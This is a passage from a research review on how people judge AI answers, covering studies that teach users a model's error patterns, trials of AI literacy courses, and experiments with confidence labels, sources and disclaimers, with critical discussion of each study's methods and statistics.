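Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the tasks. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so they had less to add. Some of its explanations also included a statement that the question lacked necessary information, which warned even participants who had received no lessons. Everyone in both experiments also received a card with general information about the AI, including its average accuracy and its accuracy on certain kinds of item, so the comparison measures only what the lessons added to that card.

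### How well programs describe a model's weaknesses

Stringham and colleagues checked whether the lessons about GPT-3.5 had failed because its errors followed no pattern. They used existing labels, such as the subject of an exam question or the skill a school maths problem requires, and calculated the error ratio for each label.

The errors did follow patterns. On the exam's maths questions, GPT-3.5's error ratio was above the 0.5 cut-off in every subject. On the exam's health questions, two subjects were above the cut-off, and they accounted for 36.7% of the errors. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems, five skills were above it, and they accounted for 37.6% of the errors. Someone who learned all five would therefore still have no warning of most of the model's errors.

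The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could find these known patterns without the labels. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched the real pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings closely agreed with a human judge's. For problems on multiplying and dividing fractions, a description that mentioned both operations scored 4. A description that mentioned fractions but emphasised addition and subtraction scored 2, and it would have taught users to distrust the model on the wrong problems.

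The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. Its descriptions scored between 2.86 and 4.47 on average, depending on the model and the questions. Those from Mozannar and colleagues' method scored between 2.40 and 3.13 in the same comparison. Stringham and colleagues consider a description that scores 4 detailed enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. Poor descriptions could therefore explain why the earlier lessons didn't help with exam questions.

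These scores may still be too high for the automatic methods, because they count how many of the known patterns a method found but ignore any false ones it added. A user who learned three real patterns and three invented ones would reject correct answers for no good reason.

### Predicting failures after teaching

For their own teaching experiment, Stringham and colleagues changed what they measured. Participants decided whether they would use the AI for each exam question, or said they were uncertain, but didn't answer the question themselves. They judged 20 questions, studied descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses from the 2023 study, and then judged the same 20 questions again in a new order.

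Of the 20 participants, 18 scored higher after the lessons. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d). But the lowest individual score after teaching was only 25%, and results varied widely by subject.

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
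| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Scores rose in nine subjects and fell in four. The lessons named almost all the subjects that improved but none of the four that got worse. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied lessons where they didn't belong. One lesson was that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and participants may have counted moral dilemmas among them. Before teaching, they predicted the model would fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, and afterwards on only three. Another lesson, that the model struggles with quantitative calculations, may have made participants distrust correct answers in statistics and machine learning.

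The overall result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers first tried to recruit participants online, but many of the six pilot participants gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. They then recruited doctoral students in their own field and those students' friends, who could ask questions about the instructions and may have tried harder than strangers would. The wider public might also have more to learn, since participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 points and those with it by 11.

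No control group judged the questions twice without lessons, so some of the gain could have come from a second attempt at familiar questions. But practice alone is unlikely to have cut the score on moral scenarios from 64% to 12%. The lessons clearly changed what people expected from the model, which helped in some subjects and hurt in others.

The scoring is a bigger concern. Five of the questions matched none of the lessons, and participants' score on these rose from zero to 63%. The correct response was apparently to recognise that no lesson applied, which nobody could have done before the lessons. If these five were among the 20 questions, they would have raised the average score by about 16 points, most or all of the reported gain. A note on the test screen also indicates that the correct choices were based on the lessons, so the score may partly measure whether participants remembered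 the advice.

The experiment suggests that motivated people can learn a short list of patterns in about an hour and apply them when a question clearly fits one. It doesn't show that they become better judges of the model in general.

### Predicting a failure and answering correctly

Someone who correctly expects the model to fail still has to find the answer. On the exam, people working alone got 52.8% of questions right. In a group with an error ratio of 0.5, the model gets about 67% right. If a participant followed the advice and answered 30 such questions alone, they would get about 16 right, and the model would get about 20.

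Advice to avoid the model raises accuracy only if the person does better than the model on that group. If h is the share of questions the person would get right alone, this requires

$$\mathrm{error\ ratio} > \frac{1-h}{h}$$

The ratio would have to be above 0.89 for the exam questions, but only above 0.27 for the traffic lights, where people alone got 78.5% right. These figures use people's average accuracy, and someone with expert knowledge of a subject could benefit at a much lower ratio. The figures fit Mozannar and colleagues' suggestion that lessons helped more with traffic lights because people were about as good at that task as the AI.

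Stringham and colleagues argue that final accuracy is a poor measure of whether teaching worked, because a participant may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still choose its answer for lack of a better one. The point is fair, but their comparison with the earlier study doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of measure. The two studies used the same lessons with different kinds of participants, and one compared separate groups while the other compared people with themselves. An experiment that measured both prediction and final answers in the same people would better show how much the choice of measure matters.

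Predicting a failure is more useful outside these experiments, where people who suspect an error can look up the answer or ask an expert. The lawyers who filed invented citations could have done either. How much this improves decisions depends on whether people act on their suspicions, and neither study measured that.

### When the model changes

On the same school maths problems, five skills were above the cut-off for GPT-3.5 but only one was for GPT-4o. At least four of the five lessons would therefore fail the researchers' standard for GPT-4o, and a user who kept following them would reject many right answers.

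Models of the same generation can differ too. Claude 3 Opus had four such skills and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku had seven. The six far newer models in *An Exam for Active Observers* succeeded on largely different items. So a list of patterns for one current model is a poor substitute for testing another, even if both do badly overall.

Both teaching studies used lessons about GPT-3.5, which was already several generations old when Stringham and colleagues published their study. Lessons may be harder to write for newer models because they make fewer errors. If a model gets 5% of 1,000 test questions wrong, a pattern with 10% coverage is based on five errors. Researchers would need a much larger set of questions to tell such a pattern from chance, and they would have to repeat the work with each new model.

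## Trials of AI literacy courses: whether trained people reject wrong answers

A lesson about one model's weak points can become outdated when the provider replaces the model. AI literacy courses aim to teach longer-lasting knowledge of how AI systems work, where they tend to fail and how to check their output. If a course works, people who have taken it should accept fewer wrong answers than people who haven't, without rejecting more right ones. Testing this requires a comparison group that didn't take the course and a mix of right and wrong answers for both groups to judge. Researchers have studied courses lasting from a few minutes to 20 hours, but they haven't tested the longer ones this way.

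### A few minutes of reading

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. Both texts began with the same introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good at, such as translating and summarising, and the control text contained nothing else.

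The longer text then explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and gave advice on writing prompts. It named kinds of task on which ChatGPT makes mistakes, including maths and logic, and showed screenshots of real errors. It also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. It ended by advising students to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts in other sources. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on this text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

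They then worked on eight puzzles from a maths contest for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o. Four of the solutions were right, and four looked trustworthy at first but contained errors that a careful reader could find. In one puzzle, a man believes that his clock is five minutes fast and that the correct time is 12:00. His clock must therefore show 12:05, but the solution started from 11:55. Students could use the solution, or reject it and choose from four other answers.

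| | Control text | Text on workings, limits and tips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted (overreliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected (underreliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Solutions misjudged, of 8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions. The seven-point difference in overreliance was not statistically significant, but the 18-point difference in underreliance was (p = 0.025). Counting both kinds of mistake, students who read the longer text misjudged slightly more solutions (last row). They were also worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, accepting right solutions only about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points in the control group.

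The warnings may have had this effect because they applied to every puzzle. All eight were maths and logic problems, so a student who had learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes in those subjects had reason to doubt every solution but no way to tell which were wrong.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made students generally distrustful, because general distrust should have lowered overreliance as well. But the students who read it accepted fewer wrong solutions, and the trial was too small to distinguish a drop of seven points from one of 18. The averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for overreliance that runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The trial doesn't rule out a useful reduction, although Puppart and Aru suspect that a larger study wouldn't find a large one. The increase in underreliance is also imprecise, with an interval of about 2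 to 33 points.

The time students took to decide is consistent with general distrust. Those who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru link to slower, more analytical thinking. But those who took longer over right solutions also rejected more of them, so longer deliberation was not a sign of better judgement. These are correlations, and students who found the puzzles hard may have been both slower and more suspicious.

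The test also gave students little chance to use what they had read. They saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT again or question its reasoning, as the text had recommended. Their only option was to solve the puzzle themselves, and many couldn't. Of the 69 times students rejected a wrong solution, they then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

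Two earlier trials of short texts had better results, according to Puppart and Aru. Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that a model became less accurate on unfamiliar data, and this reduced overreliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and underreliance with a five-minute text on AI. Puppart and Aru point out that such studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot. Chiang and Yin also told people which cases to doubt, whereas the Estonian text described ChatGPT's errors as unpredictable.

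### Fifteen minutes in the role of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) replaced reading with LLMimic, an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first choose the next word in a text, as a model does in pretraining. Next, they learn to answer questions by imitating examples, and finally they choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. After every choice, the score changes and a short explanation appears.

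Some examples deal with persuasion. Participants see manipulative text among the training material, produce messages that persuade someone to lose weight, and learn how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

The study randomly assigned 274 US adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third recommended hotels and marked some as "featured". Fan and colleagues counted participants who agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel as persuaded.

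LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people who were persuaded divided by the number who weren't, so the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, the same reduction in odds would lower that share to 37%. In the control group, 32.4% of participants agreed to give money to the chatbot that named no cause, and the reduction would lower that to about 22%.

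The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), with a confidence interval from 1% to 66% lower odds. Fan and colleagues also told participants that the payments were simulated, so some may have agreed to a payment they would have refused with their own money.

Persuasion is also different from accepting a wrong answer. Neither donating to a charity nor declining to is a mistake, so the trial doesn't measure overreliance or underreliance. The closest comparison is between legitimate and malicious requests, and LLMimic lowered the success of both. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made people more resistant in general, which would also lead them to ignore helpful advice.

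They nevertheless see signs of better discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those trained with LLMimic offered the charity more than the control group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and the malicious chatbot less ($43.18 against $60.82). But the training also affected who agreed, so these averages could differ even if no individual became more discerning. Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, but the study doesn't show that this rating was more accurate.

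The trial can't show which part of LLMimic worked. Unlike the video, the exercise was interactive, explained how models learn and included examples of manipulation, and any of these differences could explain the result. A closer comparison would give one group the same explanations and examples to read.

### A two-hour workshop

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school with pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop covered how language models generate text, why their answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why fluent writing is no reason to accept them. Pupils first discussed common problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, they then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

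Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem. Three prompts were complete, and three left out important information so that the chatbot would probably give a generic or incomplete answer. The pupils didn't know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the answer, asked follow-up questions if they wished, and wrote a solution in their own words.

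| What the researchers measured | No workshop | Workshop | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% | Yes |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% | No |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% | Yes |
| Told complete prompts from vague ones (d′) | 0.28 | 0.53 | No |
| Final score, out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 | Yes |

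The clearest improvement was in follow-up questions, which more than doubled. In the workshop group, pupils who asked them more often also wrote better solutions, scoring about five points higher out of 20. But pupils weren't assigned to ask questions, so stronger pupils may have asked more.

The workshop also led pupils to draw a sharper distinction than the other pupils did between the chatbot's answers to complete prompts and its answers to vague ones. This is the result closest to rejecting wrong answers, but it is indirect. Clerc and colleagues had verified beforehand that vague prompts tended to produce poor answers and complete prompts good ones. However, they didn't collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they couldn't check whether each answer was right. The study therefore doesn't give the share of wrong answers pupils accepted or of right answers they rejected.

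Pupils from the workshop accepted fewer vague prompts and about as many complete ones, which looks like selective scepticism. A test of whether the two changes differed was not significant (p = 0.228), and neither was the difference in d′, which measures how well pupils told the two kinds of prompt apart:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of complete prompts that a pupil accepted, F is the share of vague prompts the pupil accepted, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. If a pupil accepts both kinds equally often, d′ is 0. Both groups scored low, so even after the workshop most pupils had trouble recognising when a prompt lacked information. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on a problem once they noticed it.

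Pupils who had not taken the workshop scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they accepted it, while workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher. The workshop pupils may have learned what information a prompt has to keep.

The gain in final scores was only about one point out of 20. The two groups may have differed from the start, because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the school timetable and didn't measure the pupils' science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but were absent from the test, and if weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts in other sources, and the test came too soon to show whether the new habits would last.

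### A lecture for medical students

Training for doctors is a harder test of AI literacy, because they often can't check a diagnosis by looking up one fact. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

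With the chatbot, accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The chatbot helped on average, but more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed did worse. Students who had done worst on their own gained the most.

Students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those who improved and those who got worse reported more influence than those whose accuracy didn't change. They noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

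All the students in the pilot attended the lecture, so the results can't show how many more would have been misled by AI without it. The changes in accuracy also don't directly measure overreliance or underreliance. The 94 students whose accuracy didn't change would include any who kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing the right one, as well as any who rightly ignored bad advice.

### Twenty hours of training for physicians

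The longest course in these trials lasted 20 hours and covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial of how physicians respond to wrong advice from ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed the course.

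The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and, if they chose, recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the participants' groups graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

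| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the two groups' reasoning scores differed by 14.0 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so this average understates how much a single piece of wrong advice could matter. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points.

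On the same assumption, physicians still named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Some had probably recognised the errors, and others hadn't looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The trial doesn't report how often the physicians accepted right or wrong recommendations. But the group with sound advice gave a wrong first diagnosis in only 9.5% of cases, so the course can't have made them reject most good recommendations and misdiagnose the cases as a result. Some may have rejected good advice and still reached the right diagnosis on their own, which would hide some underreliance.

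Both groups in this trial had taken the course, but they received different advice. The difference between their results is therefore the effect of wrong advice on trained physicians, and it isn't evidence that training doesn't work. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to physicians who hadn't taken the course. The trained physicians' average loss of 14 points could mean that training halved the harm (if untrained physicians would have lost 28), made no difference (if they would also have lost 14) or doubled it (if they would have lost seven).

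Sánchez (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The trial shows that training didn't prevent the harm in this group, but it doesn't show that training is ineffective. Because trained physicians remained vulnerable, a hospital can't assume that those with a certificate in AI literacy will catch a model's errors. A later trial with similarly trained physicians tested whether accuracy ratings next to the advice would help.

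### Experience and deference to advice

Knowing more about medicine doesn't remove automation bias either. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the results don't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in hospitals.

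In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A course about AI may therefore address only part of the problem. It can explain that a language model's confident tone isn't evidence that its answer is correct, but a physician who is unsure of a diagnosis may defer to almost any plausible source.

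Errors of omission are even harder to teach about, because they give a trained user no wrong statement to question. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, so Sánchez treats it as an early signal.

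### What trained physicians gain from a model

A second trial in Pakistan suggests that trained physicians still benefit from AI, which they wouldn't if training protected them from wrong answers by making them avoid it. The trial assigned trained physicians to work either with GPT-4o and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where some of the researchers work, all 58 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise the AI's mistakes. Those with GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 43%.

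The preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* says in its abstract that it was unknown whether training leads to better reasoning when physicians have a language model. Physicians in both groups of the trial had the training, so the 28-point difference measures the effect of giving trained physicians the model, not the effect of the training.

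Sánchez reports that in an American trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The physicians didn't have to take a long AI course to participate. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Comparing the two trials might suggest that 20 hours of training raised the gain from two points to 28.

But the trials differed in other ways that could explain the contrast. Physicians without a model scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the US, so the Pakistani group had much more room to improve. The Pakistani trial also used a newer model, and its physicians worked in a different health system. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required only that physicians complete at least ten hours of training and planned no untrained group. The comparison is a good reason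 to test whether training helps physicians benefit from a model, but it can't establish that training does.

Together, the two trials in Pakistan suggest that trained physicians can gain a lot from a model and still lose accuracy when its advice is wrong. Whether they benefit overall in practice depends on how often the model errs, and in the trial with planted errors it was wrong in half the cases.

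### AI literacy and overconfidence

Courses might also do harm if they make people overconfident. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* that people with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance more when they worked with AI, possibly because people who know how a model works expect to notice its mistakes.

The study compared people who already differed in AI literacy, so it can't show that teaching causes overconfidence. Naturally confident people may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their performance, which is a particular problem when researchers ask people to rate their own literacy, as Fan and colleagues did. Enthusiasm could also explain the link, because someone who likes AI will probably read more about it, use it more and expect better results from it. In either case, a course could raise a person's literacy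 without making them more overconfident.

Other correlations are more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. They also cite Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who found less overreliance and less underreliance among people who knew more about AI. These findings don't necessarily contradict the Aalto study, because someone can be good at rejecting bad advice and still overestimate their score. But they are also only correlations, and clinicians who are familiar with machine learning may also differ in age, training or confidence in their own diagnoses.

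The randomised Estonian trial avoids this weakness. Students who read about ChatGPT's limits were no more confident in their answers than the control group, averaging 3.58 on a five-point scale compared with 3.67. This is some evidence against the idea that teaching causes overconfidence, though a four-minute text may be too short to make students feel like experts. A longer course could have a different effect, but none of the trials of longer courses compared how well trained and untrained people estimated their own performance.

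People's reports of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they do. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had practically no correlation with their final scores (r = 0.01). LLMimic raised self-reported AI literacy, but this increase didn't explain why participants were harder to persuade. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT, yet they misjudged slightly more of its solutions. A course evaluated by asking participants what they learned could therefore look successful without improving their decisions.

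### What the positive results share

In both the French workshop and LLMimic, participants practised by making a choice, seeing what followed from it and then making another. Both also explained how a model generates text and why the result can be wrong. Workshop participants practised judging prompts and answers, and the test two days later measured the same skills. LLMimic contained examples of manipulation, and its test was an attempt at persuasion.

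The explanation alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the Estonian students read much the same thing. Practicing the decision people will later have to make is a more likely reason for the better results, but the trials don't establish this because they differed in length, participants' ages and what they measured. Asking a follow-up question is also easier than finding the error in a convincing solution, so the workshop might have done no better than the text if its pupils had faced the same puzzles. Morrill and Noetel's positive result with a five-minute text also suggests that practice may not be essential.

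The trials of longer courses have weaker comparisons, so they say less about what teaching achieves.

| Trial | Teaching | Comparison group without the teaching | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | Yes, random | Right and wrong answers accepted |
| Fan and colleagues | Exercise, about 15 minutes | Yes, random | Persuasion |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop, 2 hours | Yes, by class | Use of prompts, follow-up questions |
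| Hayden and colleagues | Lecture | No | Accuracy before and after AI advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | Course, 20 hours | No | Accuracy with sound or flawed advice |

The missing trial would randomly assign people to a long, practice-based course or to no course. Researchers would then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accepted. Participants would need to be able to look things up, which most courses recommend but the Estonian test did not allow. Testing them again some months later would show whether any effect lasts.

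Such a trial should also measure how often people would have made the model's mistake without seeing it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 13 Spanish family doctors, without giving them a literacy course. An AI assistant generated suggestions during every simulated consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and in 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Still, because the doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, they would probably have made many of these mistakes anyway, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and a course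 on AI can't be expected to prevent those.

The number of participants needed is modest. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

participants, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. In the Estonian trial, the standard deviation of overreliance was 28.9 points. To detect a reduction of ten points, each group would need about 131 people, or 262 in total, which is fewer than Fan and colleagues recruited in two days. Finding people willing to complete a 20-hour course, and others willing to go without it until the trial ends, would be harder.

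## Display experiments: confidence scores, sources and warnings

Someone who has learned that chatbots make mistakes in maths still doesn't know which of eight solutions is wrong. A chatbot's interface could show a signal next to each answer, such as a confidence label, a coloured light or a warning. This helps mainly if the signal differs between right and wrong answers.

A disclaimer that appears under every answer doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and neither does the fluency of a model that always writes well. The disclaimer can still lead people to check an answer, but they learn whether it is right only from the check.

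### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's recommendation, labelled highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that half were right. People in a pilot study got only about 26% of answers right on their own, so the AI was more accurate on average.

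The researchers also chose the confidence labels. Eight puzzles had a right recommendation labelled high confidence or a wrong one labelled low confidence. Seven had the reverse, and the other five had the middle label.

| | Label fitted | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after seeing the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
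| Stayed wrong after right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows compare how often people made the mistake with how often they avoided it, and a value of 1 means equally often. When the AI was right but only slightly confident, most people who started with a wrong answer still ended with one. With misleading labels, participants were only two points more accurate after seeing the advice than before, and the gain was not statistically significant.

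Fregosi and colleagues use "well-calibrated" for single answers whose confidence label matched whether the answer was correct, although calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Every participant saw both matched and mismatched labels from the same AI. Only eight of the 15 high and low labels matched, so together they were nearly useless for finding errors, but people still followed them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels influence decisions, but it doesn't show how well people would decide with an AI whose labels were consistently reliable.

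The 20 points also include the benefit of the advice itself, because nobody saw the recommendations without labels. Everyone saw the same advice and label on a given puzzle, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the contrast.

Participants weren't good at noticing which confidence labels to trust. On a four-point scale, they rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 against 1.87). Whether the label was accurate made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A company that chose its labels by user ratings could end up with overconfident ones.

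Real confidence scores may help less than the fitting labels did. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell which of the answers with similar scores were right. In the puzzles, a fitting "highly confident" label always came with a right answer, whereas one in five answers with a calibrated score of 80% is wrong.

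A score that works for one kind of question may also fail for another. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends against presenting a model's confident wording as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task and setting. Many models' stated confidence tracks accuracy poorly, so displaying it as a label could make errors more convincing.

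### What people think "confidence" means

Users can misunderstand even a validated confidence score. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview.

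These readings lead to different decisions. A user asking about a drug has good reason to check the answer if "85% confident" means a 15% chance of error, but checking seems unnecessary if it means the AI has already verified the answer. Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, although some objected that a number didn't show how the system had calculated it.

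In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. About 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, though people may overstate how often they check. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check, and people more often looked for information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

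Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator or with one of five: a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons alone, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

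Participants rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62, the same averages as for right and wrong answers. An arbitrary confidence signal therefore affected people's judgments about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

The type of indicator had little effect on trust. Labels and source icons led to slightly higher initial trust than percentages, but trust ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator. When participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and correctness had by far the largest effect on trust.

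The indicators could still be useful despite that last finding, because people who know whether an answer is right no longer need a signal, and most users have to decide before they know. The small effects on first impressions are stronger evidence that the indicators are weak, but participants only rated a static screenshot and made no decisions. They also couldn't open the sources, which had helped people reject wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Because the confidence level was unrelated to correctness, the study can't show how much an informative signal would help.

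Interview participants said they would be especially angry about a confident answer that turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore do better with cautious confidence indicators. In the puzzle experiment, however, people ignored most of the right advice that had a low-confidence label. A cautious label is worthwhile only where following wrong advice does much more harm than missing right advice.

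### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. The 400 participants answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice generated with GPT-4o. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was right.

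A control group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability, using red below about 37% and pink between about 37% and 61%. A fourth group saw an argument or calculation that implied the answer without stating it.

The table covers only cases where the advice on an LSAT question differed from the participant's first answer. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many decisions would be wrong if the advice were right in 80 of every 100 such cases.

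| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Mistakes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 38 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 32 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 46 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 41 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed. People also appear to have followed a smaller share of the right advice, although those drops weren't statistically significant. With a model that was usually right, both could do more harm than good, as the last column shows.

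The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly increased acceptance of right advice relative to wrong advice, even though it was identical for both. One possible reason is that it led participants to reread the LSAT question, which contains everything needed to check the answer.

But this result needs to be replicated, because it is one of 36 reported comparisons with the control group and its p-value was 0.04. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve participants' final accuracy. Each person answered only two LSAT questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears every time. The Estonian students who read general warnings about ChatGPT became more likely to reject correct solutions, so a warning's effect may depend on its wording, the task and whether people can check the answer.

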